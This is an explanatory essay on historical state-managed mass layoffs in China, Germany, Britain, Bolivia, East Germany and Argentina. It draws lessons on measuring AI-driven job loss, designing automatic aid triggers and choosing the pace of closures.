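# Lessons from state-managed mass layoffs for governing rapid job loss from AI

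## State-managed mass layoffs and the cases compared

Between 1998 and 2003, China's state-owned enterprises laid off 28.18 million people, according to the government's own figure in *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (State Council Information Office, 2004). In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs, according to the magazine Asterisk. The Chinese term for these layoffs is *xiagang*, "stepping down from the post". The enterprise had no more work for these people, but for a time they remained tied to it and received an allowance.

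Other governments have also deliberately ended jobs, though never on that scale. Germany and Britain shut down their coal industries. After reunification in 1990, Germany sold or closed the state enterprises of the former East. Bolivia shut two thirds of its state tin mines in the 1980s, and a few years later Argentina cut the staff of its state oil company, YPF, to little more than a tenth of its previous size. AI could eliminate jobs at a comparable speed, and a government would then face the same decisions these governments did: how to count the losses, how fast to go, whom to dismiss and on what terms, how to find people other work, and what to do when they protest.

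### What makes a layoff state-managed

A state-managed mass layoff is defined by a government's decision to end very many jobs within a few years, usually in enterprises the state owns or finances. Hurst recounts in *Xiagang* that Chinese firms received quotas for the percentage of staff to lay off, and that some had to scramble to meet them, shedding workers they needed for efficient production. A firm that was only cutting costs would have kept those workers.

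In an ordinary recession, thousands of employers cut staff separately as demand falls. Nobody chooses how many jobs are lost in total, and many of them come back when demand recovers. In a state-managed layoff, the jobs are lost permanently, and workers know whom to blame because a known authority has chosen the industry and, at least roughly, the date. That authority has more control than a government in a recession, but it also has to find money for the people it has put out of work.

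Private layoffs are also someone's decision, but the government's role in them is mostly to set rules on notice and compensation. In the United States, employers planning large layoffs must file public notices. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses these notices to compare counties in the same state with and without sizeable announced layoffs. Votes shifted from Republicans to Democrats close to the layoffs, but support for incumbents did not clearly change. This is roughly what one would expect where voters do not see the government as the employer.

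Some cases fit the category only partly. Hurst writes that perhaps millions of workers in China's north-east had already lost their jobs informally by the end of the 1980s, in enterprises that were effectively bankrupt. The orders of 1997 exposed these earlier losses, whereas in healthier cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing the orders themselves caused most of the losses. German hard coal fits the definition only loosely, since cheap oil and imported coal started the decline and governments spent decades slowing it before they decided in 2007 when mining would end. It is included as the slowest case.

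### The basic terms

Displacement means losing a job because the work has gone, not because of anything the worker did. The term also covers jobs that employers no longer offer to newcomers. A school-leaver who would have become a miner like his father loses that opportunity when the mine stops hiring, but counts of dismissed workers don't include him.

One Bolivian miner interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *For Unemployed Tin Workers of Bolivia* received the equivalent of $1,200 in severance pay after 18 years underground and spent it on moving, basic tools and food.

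Attrition means cutting jobs by not replacing people who retire or leave. It avoids dismissals, but it needs time and an ageing workforce. Germany's lignite (brown coal) industry has both. About two thirds of its workers were already 46 or older in 2018, and the law allows coal until 2038 at the latest. *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary retirement will therefore absorb much of the job loss.

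Active labour market policy is public spending on training, job search, hiring subsidies or temporary public jobs, as opposed to payments to people while they are out of work. China tried most of these. Its state enterprises set up re-employment service centres, which paid laid-off workers an allowance, paid their social insurance and were meant to find them work. About 24 million people registered with a centre between 1998 and 2003, according to China Daily (2004). The centres had to give each of them one job consultation, three offers of job information and one training course, all free.

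The number of people laid off over a period differs from the number unemployed at one moment. The white paper that reports 28.18 million layoffs over six years also reports 8 million registered jobless in China's towns at the end of 2003. Xie (2003) put the number of laid-off state-enterprise workers who had still not found jobs at the end of 2002 at 4.1 million. All three figures can be right. The number unemployed at any moment depends on how long people stay jobless as much as on how many lose work. If a million people lose their jobs every year and each takes six months to find another, about half a million are out of work on any given day. If each takes two years, the number rises to two million.

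Someone missing from the count of registered unemployed at a given moment may have found a job, retired, or given up looking, or the employment office may have refused to register them. Hurst notes that in China only workers whose firms had failed, or who had some other special status, could register as unemployed.

### Six cases

The figures in the table below measure different things. Those for the two coal industries are falls in headcount between two dates, so they include miners who retired. The German fall runs from the peak of over 600,000 in 1957 to the closure of the last mine in 2018. For Britain, Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, gives 139,000 people in the state company's deep mines in 1984 and 7,000 in 1994. *Colliery Closures and the Decline of the UK Coal Industry* (1997) likewise finds a fall of more than 90% in the ten years after the miners' strike of 1984–85. It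 is unclear which workers the Hansard series counts. The minister who supplied it described it as underground workers, but *State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024) gives its 1980 figure, 237,000, as the workforce of the whole industry.

The Bolivian figure of 21,000 dismissed out of 27,500 comes from the Los Angeles Times. Cajías de la Vega (2010), in *Crisis, diáspora y reconstitución de la memoria histórica de los mineros bolivianos*, gives a higher starting workforce of about 30,000 state miners. The YPF figures come from José Estenssoro, who ran the company. Jaitte (2010), in *La lucha de los petroleros contra la privatización de YPF*, quotes him as saying that it had 52,000 permanent and temporary staff in 1990 and fewer than 6,000 after the cuts. The Oil & Gas Journal's *YPF of Argentina Spells Out Plan for Privately Owned Firm* reports 7,500 on the payroll in 1993 and another 1,000 due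 to go in 1994, which is roughly consistent with Estenssoro's figure.

Between 1990 and 1994, an agency called the Treuhand sold or closed East Germany's state enterprises, which employed about four million people at the start. On average, seven in ten lost their jobs, according to the German history site Orte der Einheit.

China's layoff total is the most disputed. Lan and Zhu (2026), in *Short-Term Pain, Long-Term Stain*, put it at over 40 million. The share of workers who lost their jobs also depends on which employers are counted. China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights organisation, estimates that six in ten state-enterprise workers lost their jobs between 1998 and 2004. The white paper's figures imply that employment in all state-owned units fell by a third between 1990 and 2003, but that category includes government offices and schools as well as firms.

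| Case | Years | Jobs lost | Share of the workforce concerned | Type of government | Main policy | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hard coal | 1957–2018 | about 600,000 | all | elected | subsidies to slow the decline; early retirement; transfers to other jobs | unions mostly accepted the end |
| British coal | 1984–1994 | about 132,000 | 95% | elected | pit closures, then privatisation | year-long strike, which the miners lost |
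| Bolivian tin | from 1985 | 21,000 | 76% | elected | mine closures; severance; temporary public jobs | state of siege; miners' movement collapsed |
| East Germany | 1990–1994 | about 3 million | 70–75% | elected | fast sale or closure through the Treuhand | grave conflicts and a long public dispute |
| Argentina's YPF | early 1990s | about 46,000 | 88% | elected | severance and privatisation | scattered local resistance; the sale went through |
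| China's state enterprises | 1998–2003 | 28 million (official); over 40 million (Lan and Zhu) | about 60% | one-party | layoff quotas; allowances; re-employment service centres | very many protests; the regime survived; trust fell |

The last column simplifies histories that people still dispute. German unions mostly accepted the phase-out, according to the World Resources Institute's *Germany*, and in 2007 they signed an agreement with the coal companies and the federal and state governments on how to manage its final stage. In Bolivia, an elected president used tanks to stop a miners' march on the capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bolivia Imposes State of Siege; March Halted*. Estenssoro boasted that YPF had shrunk "without strikes", but Jaitte lists hunger strikes, stoppages and a road blockade. In China, a Hong Kong monitoring group counted 60,000 worker protests in 1998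 and 100,000 in 1999, according to Wen's *Fighting for Harmony* (2009). Lan and Zhu found that more than a decade later, people in the counties with the most layoffs reported less confidence in government and its officials.

### Why people concerned with AI look at these cases

Forecasts of job loss from AI can't be checked against a direct precedent. These layoffs are still a useful comparison because they were fast, except in German coal, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the workers and their towns, and what they came to think of the government.

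Asterisk links the layoffs to attitudes toward AI most directly. In surveys, more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The essay argues that part of this enthusiasm is fear, because people who watched the layoffs of the 1990s learned that nobody would wait for those who fell behind, and so they hurry to adopt whatever comes next. This is plausible, but the surveys cannot confirm it because, as the essay acknowledges, asking whether AI does more good than harm does not distinguish people who are delighted from people who feel they have no choice.

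Governments set quotas for state-managed layoffs, but private firms will make most of the decisions to replace people with AI, and no government will have set the number of jobs to cut. How governments paid and placed laid-off workers may therefore carry over more easily than how they set the pace of layoffs.

### What six unlike cases can show

Historians, economists and journalists wrote about these six cases often because something went badly wrong, so they are not a random sample. According to the Hansard series, British deep mines lost 420,000 jobs between 1957 and 1970, three times as many as in the decade after 1984, yet the earlier decline is far less famous. An industry that shrinks through retirements gives reporters little to cover, so quiet successes are probably missing from the record, as are some quiet disasters. Furnaro and colleagues note that East Germany's textile industry,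 which employed mostly women and foreigners, disappeared after reunification with no major protest and no programme to ease the job losses, while the miners got support and public attention. The amount of protest on record depends on which workers were organised as well as on which were hurt.

The cases also differ in several ways at once. China is the only one-party state in the table and by far the largest case, so comparing rows cannot separate the effect of the regime from the effect of scale. German hard coal cut jobs the most slowly, but its miners also had generous pensions and, by law, half the seats on the supervisory boards of the large coal companies. Furnaro and colleagues warn against expecting the same policies to work where social and labour protection is weaker. In every case, falling prices, foreign competition or old machinery was also destroying jobs, so nobody can say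 exactly how many would have been lost without the government's cuts.

Some of the witnesses are partisan. Estenssoro was defending his own programme, and Jaitte says he writes from the standpoint of the defeated. According to Asterisk, most of the Chinese record has been censored or omitted.

A handful of cases can show that something is possible, such as closing an industry without putting its miners directly into unemployment, or a government laying off tens of millions of people and staying in power. They can also show, step by step, how a policy failed. Comparisons within one country are stronger than comparisons between rows of the table. Lan and Zhu, for example, compare Chinese counties that had many layoffs with counties that had few, so the regime and the period are the same on both sides. Their result holds for China, but applying it elsewhere needs a separate argument.

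### Careful AI governance and what it needs

Careful AI governance consists of the rules, testing, oversight and agreements that let a society check advanced AI, and slow it where needed, before it does harm. It depends on technical knowledge and on four political conditions that mass job loss could strengthen or weaken.

One is attention, because ministers and legislators can deal with only so much at once. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports on small surveys in which Matt Sheehan asks influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks from AI. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. That rise pushed other risks down the ranking, though people may worry about those no less than before.

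Another is administrative capacity, meaning enough competent officials to test systems, inspect companies and enforce the law. According to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*, a recent Chinese court ruling on AI and layoffs is unlikely to protect many workers, because China has historically enforced its labour law poorly. Safety rules would have the same problem wherever enforcement is weak.

Governance of this kind also needs public trust, because most people cannot check for themselves whether officials are right that a system is dangerous or safe. If Lan and Zhu are right, prosperity does not restore trust lost through layoffs, since trust stayed low even among laid-off workers whose material conditions had substantially improved.

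The last factor is willingness to accept delay, since every test or pause postpones some benefit. Wen writes that in 1999, with exports stalling, growth falling and protests spreading, Beijing drew back from its most aggressive enterprise reforms and resumed them only in 2003. That record is less absolute than the account in Asterisk, which holds that slowing development was never an option for China's policymakers and quotes the maxim that those who fall behind get beaten.

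## Counting the people who lose work

A government has to know how many jobs are being lost, and where, before it can slow the losses or compensate people for them. In the late 1990s, China's official unemployment rate was a poor guide to them. The registered urban rate was 3.1% in 1997, when the Communist Party told state enterprises to cut staff, and only 4.3% at the end of 2003, after those enterprises had laid off 28 million people.

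### Why the official Chinese rate barely moved

The unemployment rate counted people who had registered as jobless with a local employment office. Most *xiagang* workers could not register because they were still officially employees of their enterprises. A machinist could spend years laid off, with no real chance of getting his job back, and never appear in the unemployment figures.

Yang (1999), in *Facing Unemployment*, tried to work out a truer figure for 1997, starting from the 14.35 million laid-off workers in the government's labour yearbook. (Another report from the same statistics bureau said 12 million.) Many of them had since found work or retired early. Yang assumed that this was true of 45%, which leaves 7.9 million without a job. Adding the 5.7 million registered unemployed and about 840,000 jobless migrants from the countryside gives 14.4 million. With 202.1 million people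 in urban jobs, the rate is then:

14.4 / (202.1 + 14.4) ≈ 6.7%

If all 14.35 million had still been out of work, the same sum would give 9.4%. Nearly three points of that rate therefore depend on a guess about how many people had found other work, and China's re-employment counts are disputed. The statistics bureau also surveyed a sample of people, asking whether they had work or were looking for it, and got 4.9% for the same year. It published that result in the labour yearbook, but the registered rate remained the official one.

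### What household surveys found

In *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China*, Feng, Hu and Moffitt (2015) used the Urban Household Survey instead of the registers. The survey resembles the one behind the official US unemployment rate, and they had its records for every province and every year from 1988 to 2009. The sample was 36,529 people in 2001 and more than 92,000 in 2002. Interviewers put each person into one of fifteen categories, such as state employee, retired person or housewife, which the economists grouped into employed, unemployed and outside the labour force. People counted as unemployed only if they were available for work and looking for it, or were graduates or ex-soldiers waiting for the state to assign them a job. The sample contained too many older and educated people, so the economists reweighted it to match the censuses by age, sex, education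 and province.

Unemployment measured this way averaged 3.9% in 1988–95, 6.6% in 1995–2002 and 10.9% in 2002–09. The official average for 2002–09 was 4.2%.

Even the corrected unemployment rate leaves out most of the fall in employment, because it covers only the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one. The labour force shrank from an average of 83.1% of working-age urban residents in 1988–95 to about 74% in 2002–09. Out of every 100 of these residents, about 80 had a job in 1988–95, 3 were unemployed and 17 were outside the labour force. In 2002–09, about 66 had a job, 8 were unemployed and 26 were outside the labour force. The number with a job therefore fell by 14, while the number unemployed rose by only 5.

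Layoffs do not explain all of this. China greatly expanded its universities after 1999, so many of the young people who left the labour force were studying. Rural migrants were also competing for low-paid jobs. Changes to the survey may account for part of the rise too, since the unemployment rate jumped from 8.8% in 2001 to 11.4% in 2002, when the statistics bureau changed the questionnaire and sample design. But the rate had already been rising by about a percentage point a year before that, and it rose faster in the regions with the most layoffs. The north-east lost 7.3 million state-enterprise jobs between 1995 and 2002, 42% of its 1995 total.

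Feng, Hu and Moffitt later revised their estimates for the three periods to 3.7%, 6.2% and 9.5%, according to their summary of the published version. All of these figures cover only people with a local urban *hukou*, the household registration that entitles residents to local benefits. Including migrants lowers unemployment after 2000 to between 5% and 7%, mainly because migrants who found no work went home to their villages. That lower range is accurate for the cities as a whole, but a government using it to plan aid would overlook how badly established urban workers were doing. In the 2015 estimates, unemployment in 2002–09 averaged 18.3% among young urban women without a college education and 1.2% among older men with a degree.

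### Layoffs that entered the count late

Official layoff counts also got the timing wrong, because they included people who had lost their jobs informally years before. Hurst writes that in the 1980s Chinese law did not yet have a "laid-off" category, and officials avoided calling anyone "unemployed" because the term was so politically charged. He writes that at least thirty million workers had been laid off by the end of 1998, and asks how many of them had really lost their jobs in the previous two years.

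The household survey partly supports Hurst. Unemployment was rising from 1995, two years before the Party congress that supposedly began the layoffs. The survey fits less well with his suggestion that perhaps millions of north-eastern workers had lost jobs and incomes by the end of the 1980s, because measured unemployment there averaged only 3.6% in 1988–95, slightly below the national figure. Workers who kept a nominal tie to their enterprise might have told interviewers that they were employed. To test for this, Feng and his co-authors counted state-enterprise workers aged 35 and over as unemployed if they had no wage income. That raised the average unemployment rate for 1995–2002 from 6.6% to 7.2% but hardly changed the rate for the earlier period. Either there were fewer hidden layoffs in the 1980s than Hurst thinks, or many of the workers affected were younger or still drew some pay.

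A surge in announced layoffs can therefore mean that managers have become freer to announce them. The same caution applies to job cuts that American employers now attribute to AI.

### What employers say about AI

The most quoted figures on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps companies' dismissed staff find new work. It counts the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's data.

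Announced cuts from all causes fell by 41% over the same months, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92% after an exceptional 2025, so the lower total is weak evidence that AI is doing little damage. Announced cuts in the technology sector rose by 16%.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records the reasons employers give, not independently measured causes. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are weak, may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. The magazine usefully suggests checking whether a company's plan specifies the work to be redesigned, because a plan that doesn't looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

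Announcements can also undercount the jobs lost to AI. A firm that fears bad publicity may cut jobs without mentioning AI, as some Chinese firms do, and a firm that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to announce. Announcements are a poor guide to timing, too. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so some of those jobs will exist for years. The monthly totals also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November and, according to CFi.CN's comparison, for fewer than 1,320 in October.

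Some analysts set the losses against jobs that AI creates. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. A government deciding whom to help needs the gross losses, because few of the people who lost office jobs are likely to have taken the construction jobs.

### Payrolls and missing hires

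Payroll figures do not depend on what employers say about their motives. Employment in finance, information, and professional and business services peaked in April 2023 and had fallen 2% by June 2026, while employment in the rest of the economy grew 3.7%, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). These sectors normally lose jobs only in recessions.

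*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since its peak, so more than half of the gap is growth that never happened. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place".

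They do not attribute the whole gap to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) observes that the decline began long before AI threatened jobs widely. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed growth path. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for instance because the workforce is ageing, the gap shrinks by nearly half a million jobs. The assumed path could equally be too low, if cheap credit or a strong economy would have produced faster growth.

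RAISE US has its own interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. This interest is a reason to check the trend line, though it is hard to say which way such partners would push the result.

If AI is behind part of the gap, beginners would probably be affected first. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, two Harvard researchers, point out that people in many skilled occupations start with routine but demanding tasks, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents, which AI can now do. Job postings give some support to this. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it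 hardly changed. The fall is modest, and postings are an imperfect measure of hiring because firms can advertise one post several times or never fill it. Firms can also keep the entry-level label but change the job, which a count of postings would miss. The consultancy PwC concluded that entry-level work has not disappeared but that employers now ask for things young applicants can't offer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*).

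To separate AI from other causes, economists often compare occupations by exposure, a score for how much of the work a language model could do. If hiring falls more in the exposed occupations, AI may be the cause. But exposed occupations share other traits, such as being easy to do from home. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and across detailed US occupations the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even without AI, firms might hire less in these occupations because beginners are harder to train remotely. Exposure scores also don't distinguish jobs where AI will replace workers from jobs where it will make them so productive that employers want more of them.

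The evidence against a large effect comes mostly from economy-wide data. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data do not show AI "replacing" workers en masse. CFi.CN reports that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, although large companies that adopt it cut staff more often and early-career workers suffer more.

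These findings rule out a shock on the Chinese scale but are compatible with 1.5 million missing jobs, which is less than 1% of the US labour force. If everyone affected were out of work and searching, the unemployment rate would be less than a percentage point higher. The actual effect would be smaller, because many of them will have taken other jobs, stayed in education or stopped looking. As of late 2026, AI appears to have displaced people mainly by keeping them out of first jobs in a few office occupations, and nobody appears to have a reliable count of them.

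### A threshold that releases aid

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a policy paper from the research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that policymakers should enact help now, even though the pace and size of AI job loss are uncertain. One way to do this is with an automatic trigger, a legal rule that releases aid when a published figure crosses a set level. American unemployment insurance already has one, which gives jobless people extra weeks of benefit when unemployment in their state rises far enough. A legislature can pass such a rule while job losses are small, and it costs little if they stay small.

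A better main indicator than the unemployment rate is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. Most people in that range have finished studying and few have retired, and the share falls when people lose work, whether they then register as unemployed, look for another job or give up. The unemployment rate would repeat China's mistake of missing everyone who stops looking. Employers' announcements would be worse, because firms could influence the aid by what they blame for layoffs. Since the 25-to-54 share largely leaves out school-leavers and graduates, governments should also use payroll tax records to track how many people are hired into their first regular job, both in occupations with high AI exposure and in all others.

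A statistics office could check announced cuts and job advertisements every month as an early warning, which would not by itself trigger the release of funds. Every quarter, it would publish the employment share and first hires for each region, since a national average can hide a regional collapse like the one in China's north-east. Once a year, it would use tax records to trace where people who left jobs had gone.

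Suppose a region has one million residents aged 25 to 54 and a law with two rules. Under the first, general aid starts when the share of them with jobs has been at least one percentage point below its base level for two consecutive quarters. Under the second, part of the money goes to subsidies for hiring beginners if first hires in exposed occupations have fallen by at least ten percentage points more than elsewhere.

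| | Base level | Now (second quarter running) |
|---|---|---|
| In the labour force | 840,000 | 822,000 |
| Unemployed | 33,600 | 35,300 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| With a job | 806,400 | 786,700 |
| Employment share | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| First hires per quarter, exposed occupations | 5,000 | 3,750 (down 25%) |
| First hires per quarter, other occupations | 12,000 | 11,400 (down 5%) |

General aid starts because 19,700 fewer people have jobs and the employment share is down two points, even though unemployment has risen by only 0.3 points, which few governments would treat as an emergency. The subsidies start too, because first hires have fallen by 20 points more in exposed occupations than in others. If the law provides $12,000 a year for each missing job, the region receives about $236 million a year. Payments stop once the employment share has been within half a point of the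 base for two quarters.

In this example, nobody has to prove that AI caused any particular job loss. That makes the aid faster, and fairer to someone whose job disappeared for another reason, but the rule will also pay out in ordinary recessions. A government that wants to spend less can raise the threshold.

The rule can still fail if its details are poorly chosen. A survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.1 points when the employment share is 80%, so chance alone could set off a one-point trigger or keep it from going off. With 40,000 people, slightly more than China's national sample in 2001, the margin is about 0.4 points. The base should be a fixed period, adjusted for changes in the population's age. If it were the average of the previous three years, a steady decline of 0.4 points a year would never set off the trigger, because the base would fall too and stay only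 0.8 points above the current share. The figures should also come from a statistics office that publishes them on fixed dates. China's registered unemployment figures passed through layers of local officials before reaching Beijing, and Feng and colleagues list possible manipulation along the way among the reasons the official rate was too low.

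## Choosing the pace: German coal, British coal and East Germany

Once a government knows which jobs will disappear, it has to choose how quickly to end them and how much to spend on the people who hold them. West Germany closed its hard coal mines over sixty years and spent heavily for most of that time. Britain closed most of its pits within a decade and offered miners a lump sum to leave. East Germany lost about a third of all its jobs in four years, yet western taxpayers spent far more on East Germany each year than they ever had on coal. People who argue for slow closure usually have the German miners in mind, and they can easily credit the slow pace with results that came from the spending.

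### German hard coal

Cheap oil became plentiful after the Suez crisis ended, and German hard coal employment fell quickly at first, from about 600,000 in 1957 to 287,000 in 1967. Until the mid-1960s these job losses did not raise unemployment in the Ruhr, the largest coalfield, because steel and metal firms were hiring, as Furnaro and colleagues explain. The government also offered early retirement, retraining and 16,000 short-term jobs, which it financed partly with a tax on imported oil.

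Then steel also went into crisis, and miners had fewer other jobs to move to. From then on, policy aimed mainly to slow coal's decline. In 1968, 25 mining companies merged into one, Ruhrkohle AG, later called RAG. The merged company could close its worst pits first and move the miners to better ones, while a small owner whose only pit failed would have had to dismiss them. Union representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board, with a neutral member to break ties, so managers could hardly push through a closure plan that the union rejected outright.

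Transfers work only while other pits remain open, and a shrinking industry has fewer each year. The alternative was early retirement. From 1971, underground miners could stop working at 50 and surface workers at 57, and they received "adjustment money" for up to five years until their pensions began. The federal government paid two thirds of it and the coal-mining states the rest.

The pits also needed customers, because German coal had cost more than imported coal since 1964. According to *Coal 2018*, a history from the coal industry's own association (Weberink, 2018), a 1980 contract kept them in business. Power companies agreed to buy set amounts of German coal, rising over time, until 1995, and electricity customers covered the extra cost through a levy known as the "coal penny". The scheme's cost peaked at the equivalent of €3.2 billion in 1994, the year the Constitutional Court ruled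 the levy unconstitutional. After 1995 the money had to come out of the general budget, and politicians began to debate a quick end to the subsidies.

By then the subsidies were hard to defend. A tonne of German hard coal cost DM 280 to produce and sold for DM 70 to 80 on the world market, according to *Miners' revolt ends in "corporatist" compromise* (1997), a report from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. Each mining job cost taxpayers DM 130,000 in 1996. The federal government proposed to cut its own annual support from DM 9 billion to DM 4 billion by 2005, which would have left 30,000 of the remaining 85,000 jobs.

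The miners' response was less orderly than German coal's reputation for consensus suggests. In February 1997 they formed a human chain of about 100 kilometres across the Ruhr, with the company's support. In March they went on strike, occupied pits and town halls, and marched into the zone around the government buildings in Bonn where demonstrations were illegal. Their union seemed to be losing control of them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl postponed the talks to avoid negotiating under pressure from the protests.

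The two sides settled on 13 March. The federal and state governments promised DM 68 billion (about €35 billion) up to 2005, and RAG promised to make nobody redundant. The miners gained that promise and, on the estimates of the time, about 7,000 more jobs in 2005. The protest did not secure a larger subsidy for 2005 itself, which at DM 5.3 billion was slightly below the DM 5.5 billion in the original plan once the state's share is included. Eurofound reported that a later pay agreement let the company and union spread the remaining work by adding unworked shifts.

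In 2007, when the industry still employed about 33,000 people, the government, the coal states, RAG and the union agreed to end subsidised mining by 2018. Various organisations argued that stopping in 2012 would save €4 billion to €10 billion in subsidies and environmental damage, and that some of the savings could pay for retraining. Unions, producers and many Social Democrats replied that a later date would let more miners reach retirement. Underground miners could retire early at 50, so a 2012 closure would have covered those who were at least 45 in 2007, while the 2018 closure covered those who were at least 39. Some of the younger men moved within the industry or retrained. World Resources Institute puts the number who relocated to other coal-producing work at about 10,600.

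The federal government gave hard coal €289 billion in direct subsidies between 1950 and 2008, or €331 billion including indirect ones such as tax relief, and spent roughly another €12 billion from 2009 to 2018. The results in the Ruhr were mixed. The region lost 839,000 production jobs between 1960 and 2001 and gained 801,000 service jobs, though these tended to pay less. It had few universities at first and 22 by 2014, but its northern districts still have above-average unemployment and high child poverty. Brauers, Herpich and colleagues (2018) write in *Coal transition in Germany* that unemployment in the Ruhr rose strongly despite the careful treatment of miners, which suggests that the run-down also hurt other people, such as school-leavers and suppliers' staff.

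### British coal

Halil Senturk, a Ruhr miner who joined the 1997 protests, had visited Durham and Yorkshire, where he "saw what happened to the mining community". He told the Financial Times that he and his workmates wanted to prevent the same in Germany, according to Workers' Liberty (2009), a British socialist group.

The British coal industry also depended on subsidies. In March 1984 the National Coal Board, the state company that ran the pits, announced that it would close about 20 of them and cut 20,000 jobs. The National Union of Mineworkers, led by Arthur Scargill, went on strike without holding a national ballot. At the peak 142,000 miners were on strike, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2025). Most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, partly because there had been no national ballot. The power stations had also stockpiled coal.

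Police forces from across the country sent officers to the coalfields to keep the roads and pit gates open for men who wanted to work. They made more than 11,000 arrests. In June 1984 police charged into a mass picket at the Orgreave coking works in South Yorkshire, and prosecutors then accused 95 of the pickets of serious public-order offences. The trials collapsed in 1985 amid doubts about the police evidence. The strike had already ended that March, when the miners returned to work with no agreement on closures.

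After it won, the government began to withdraw its support. A third of the mines closed in 1985 and 1986. Of the more than 200 mines open at the start of the 1980s, 26 were still working in 1994. The Coal Board said it would avoid compulsory redundancies, as RAG did later. But a British miner who volunteered to leave received a lump sum instead of an income until his pension. Men under 50 were offered £1,000 for each year of service, so a miner with twenty years underground could leave with £20,000.

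*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much British miners lost when they left the industry. The researchers used a survey in which employers report the pay of one in a hundred British employees, and found 2,152 people aged 25 to 55 who left coal mining for good between 1979 and 1995. They matched each to a manual worker in manufacturing with similar age, earnings and hours. In the year after leaving, the miners' earnings were 80% to 90% lower than they would otherwise have been. Fifteen years later they were still 20% to 30% lower. The total loss was four to six years' pay.

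At the upper end, the loss is about £100,000 in 2000 prices. The £20,000 lump sum was worth about £36,000 in the same prices, so it replaced roughly a third to a half of the loss. The upper figure is probably too high, because it treats anyone who disappeared from the payroll data as earning nothing, even if he had become self-employed. The sample also includes men who were glad to take the money and stop working. On the other hand, the miners were compared with British manufacturing workers, who were losing their jobs in large numbers in the same years. A comparison with workers in a healthier industry would have shown larger losses.

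Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill, at Sheffield Hallam University, studied places instead of individuals. They used labour-market accounting, which means they counted the men's jobs an area had lost and calculated how much of the loss was accounted for by new local jobs, commuting, moving away, unemployment and leaving the labour force. In an early study, they found official unemployment of 10% to 15% in pit villages and estimated that the real rate among men could be 30%, according to Times Higher Education. The official figure left out men whom the authorities counted as permanently sick, retired early or on training schemes.

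Two decades after the strike, *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) found a strong recovery in men's employment, but the coalfields of England and Wales still had 90,000 coal jobs to replace, according to Personnel Today. The share of working-age men outside the labour force had doubled between 1981 and 2001, to more than one in five. This makes the cost of the British closures hard to calculate, because the state saved the coal subsidies but, as Fothergill told Channel 4 News, "we're paying to keep people on benefit instead".

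Forty years after the strike, almost all the former miners have reached pension age, so any remaining gap with the rest of the country affects their children and grandchildren. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) counts 57 employee jobs in the former coalfields for every 100 working-age residents, against 73 nationally. One in six residents aged 16 to 64 claims an out-of-work benefit. Warehouses now employ more than 175,000 people in the former coalfields, nearly as many as coal did just before the strike, but they are concentrated in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Nottinghamshire. Elsewhere many people commute, which can work well where a city is close. The isolated villages have done worst, and some would have struggled however slowly their pits had closed.

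### East Germany

The most important decision about pace in East Germany concerned the currency. On 1 July 1990, three months before reunification, East Germany adopted the Deutschmark, and wages converted at one to one. Its exporters had been spending on average about 4.4 East German marks to earn one Deutschmark, so goods that sold in the West for DM 1 could now cost up to DM 4.40 to make. At the same time, East German shoppers switched to western goods, and customers in the collapsing Soviet bloc could not pay in hard currency. Wages then rose quickly towards western levels, far ahead of productivity.

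The West German central bank had recommended a rate of two to one. The government chose the higher rate largely because East Germans wanted it and because lower wages would have encouraged more of them to move west, as hundreds of thousands were already doing. After that, most industrial firms in the East could not cover their costs, and any slower programme would have had to pay their losses.

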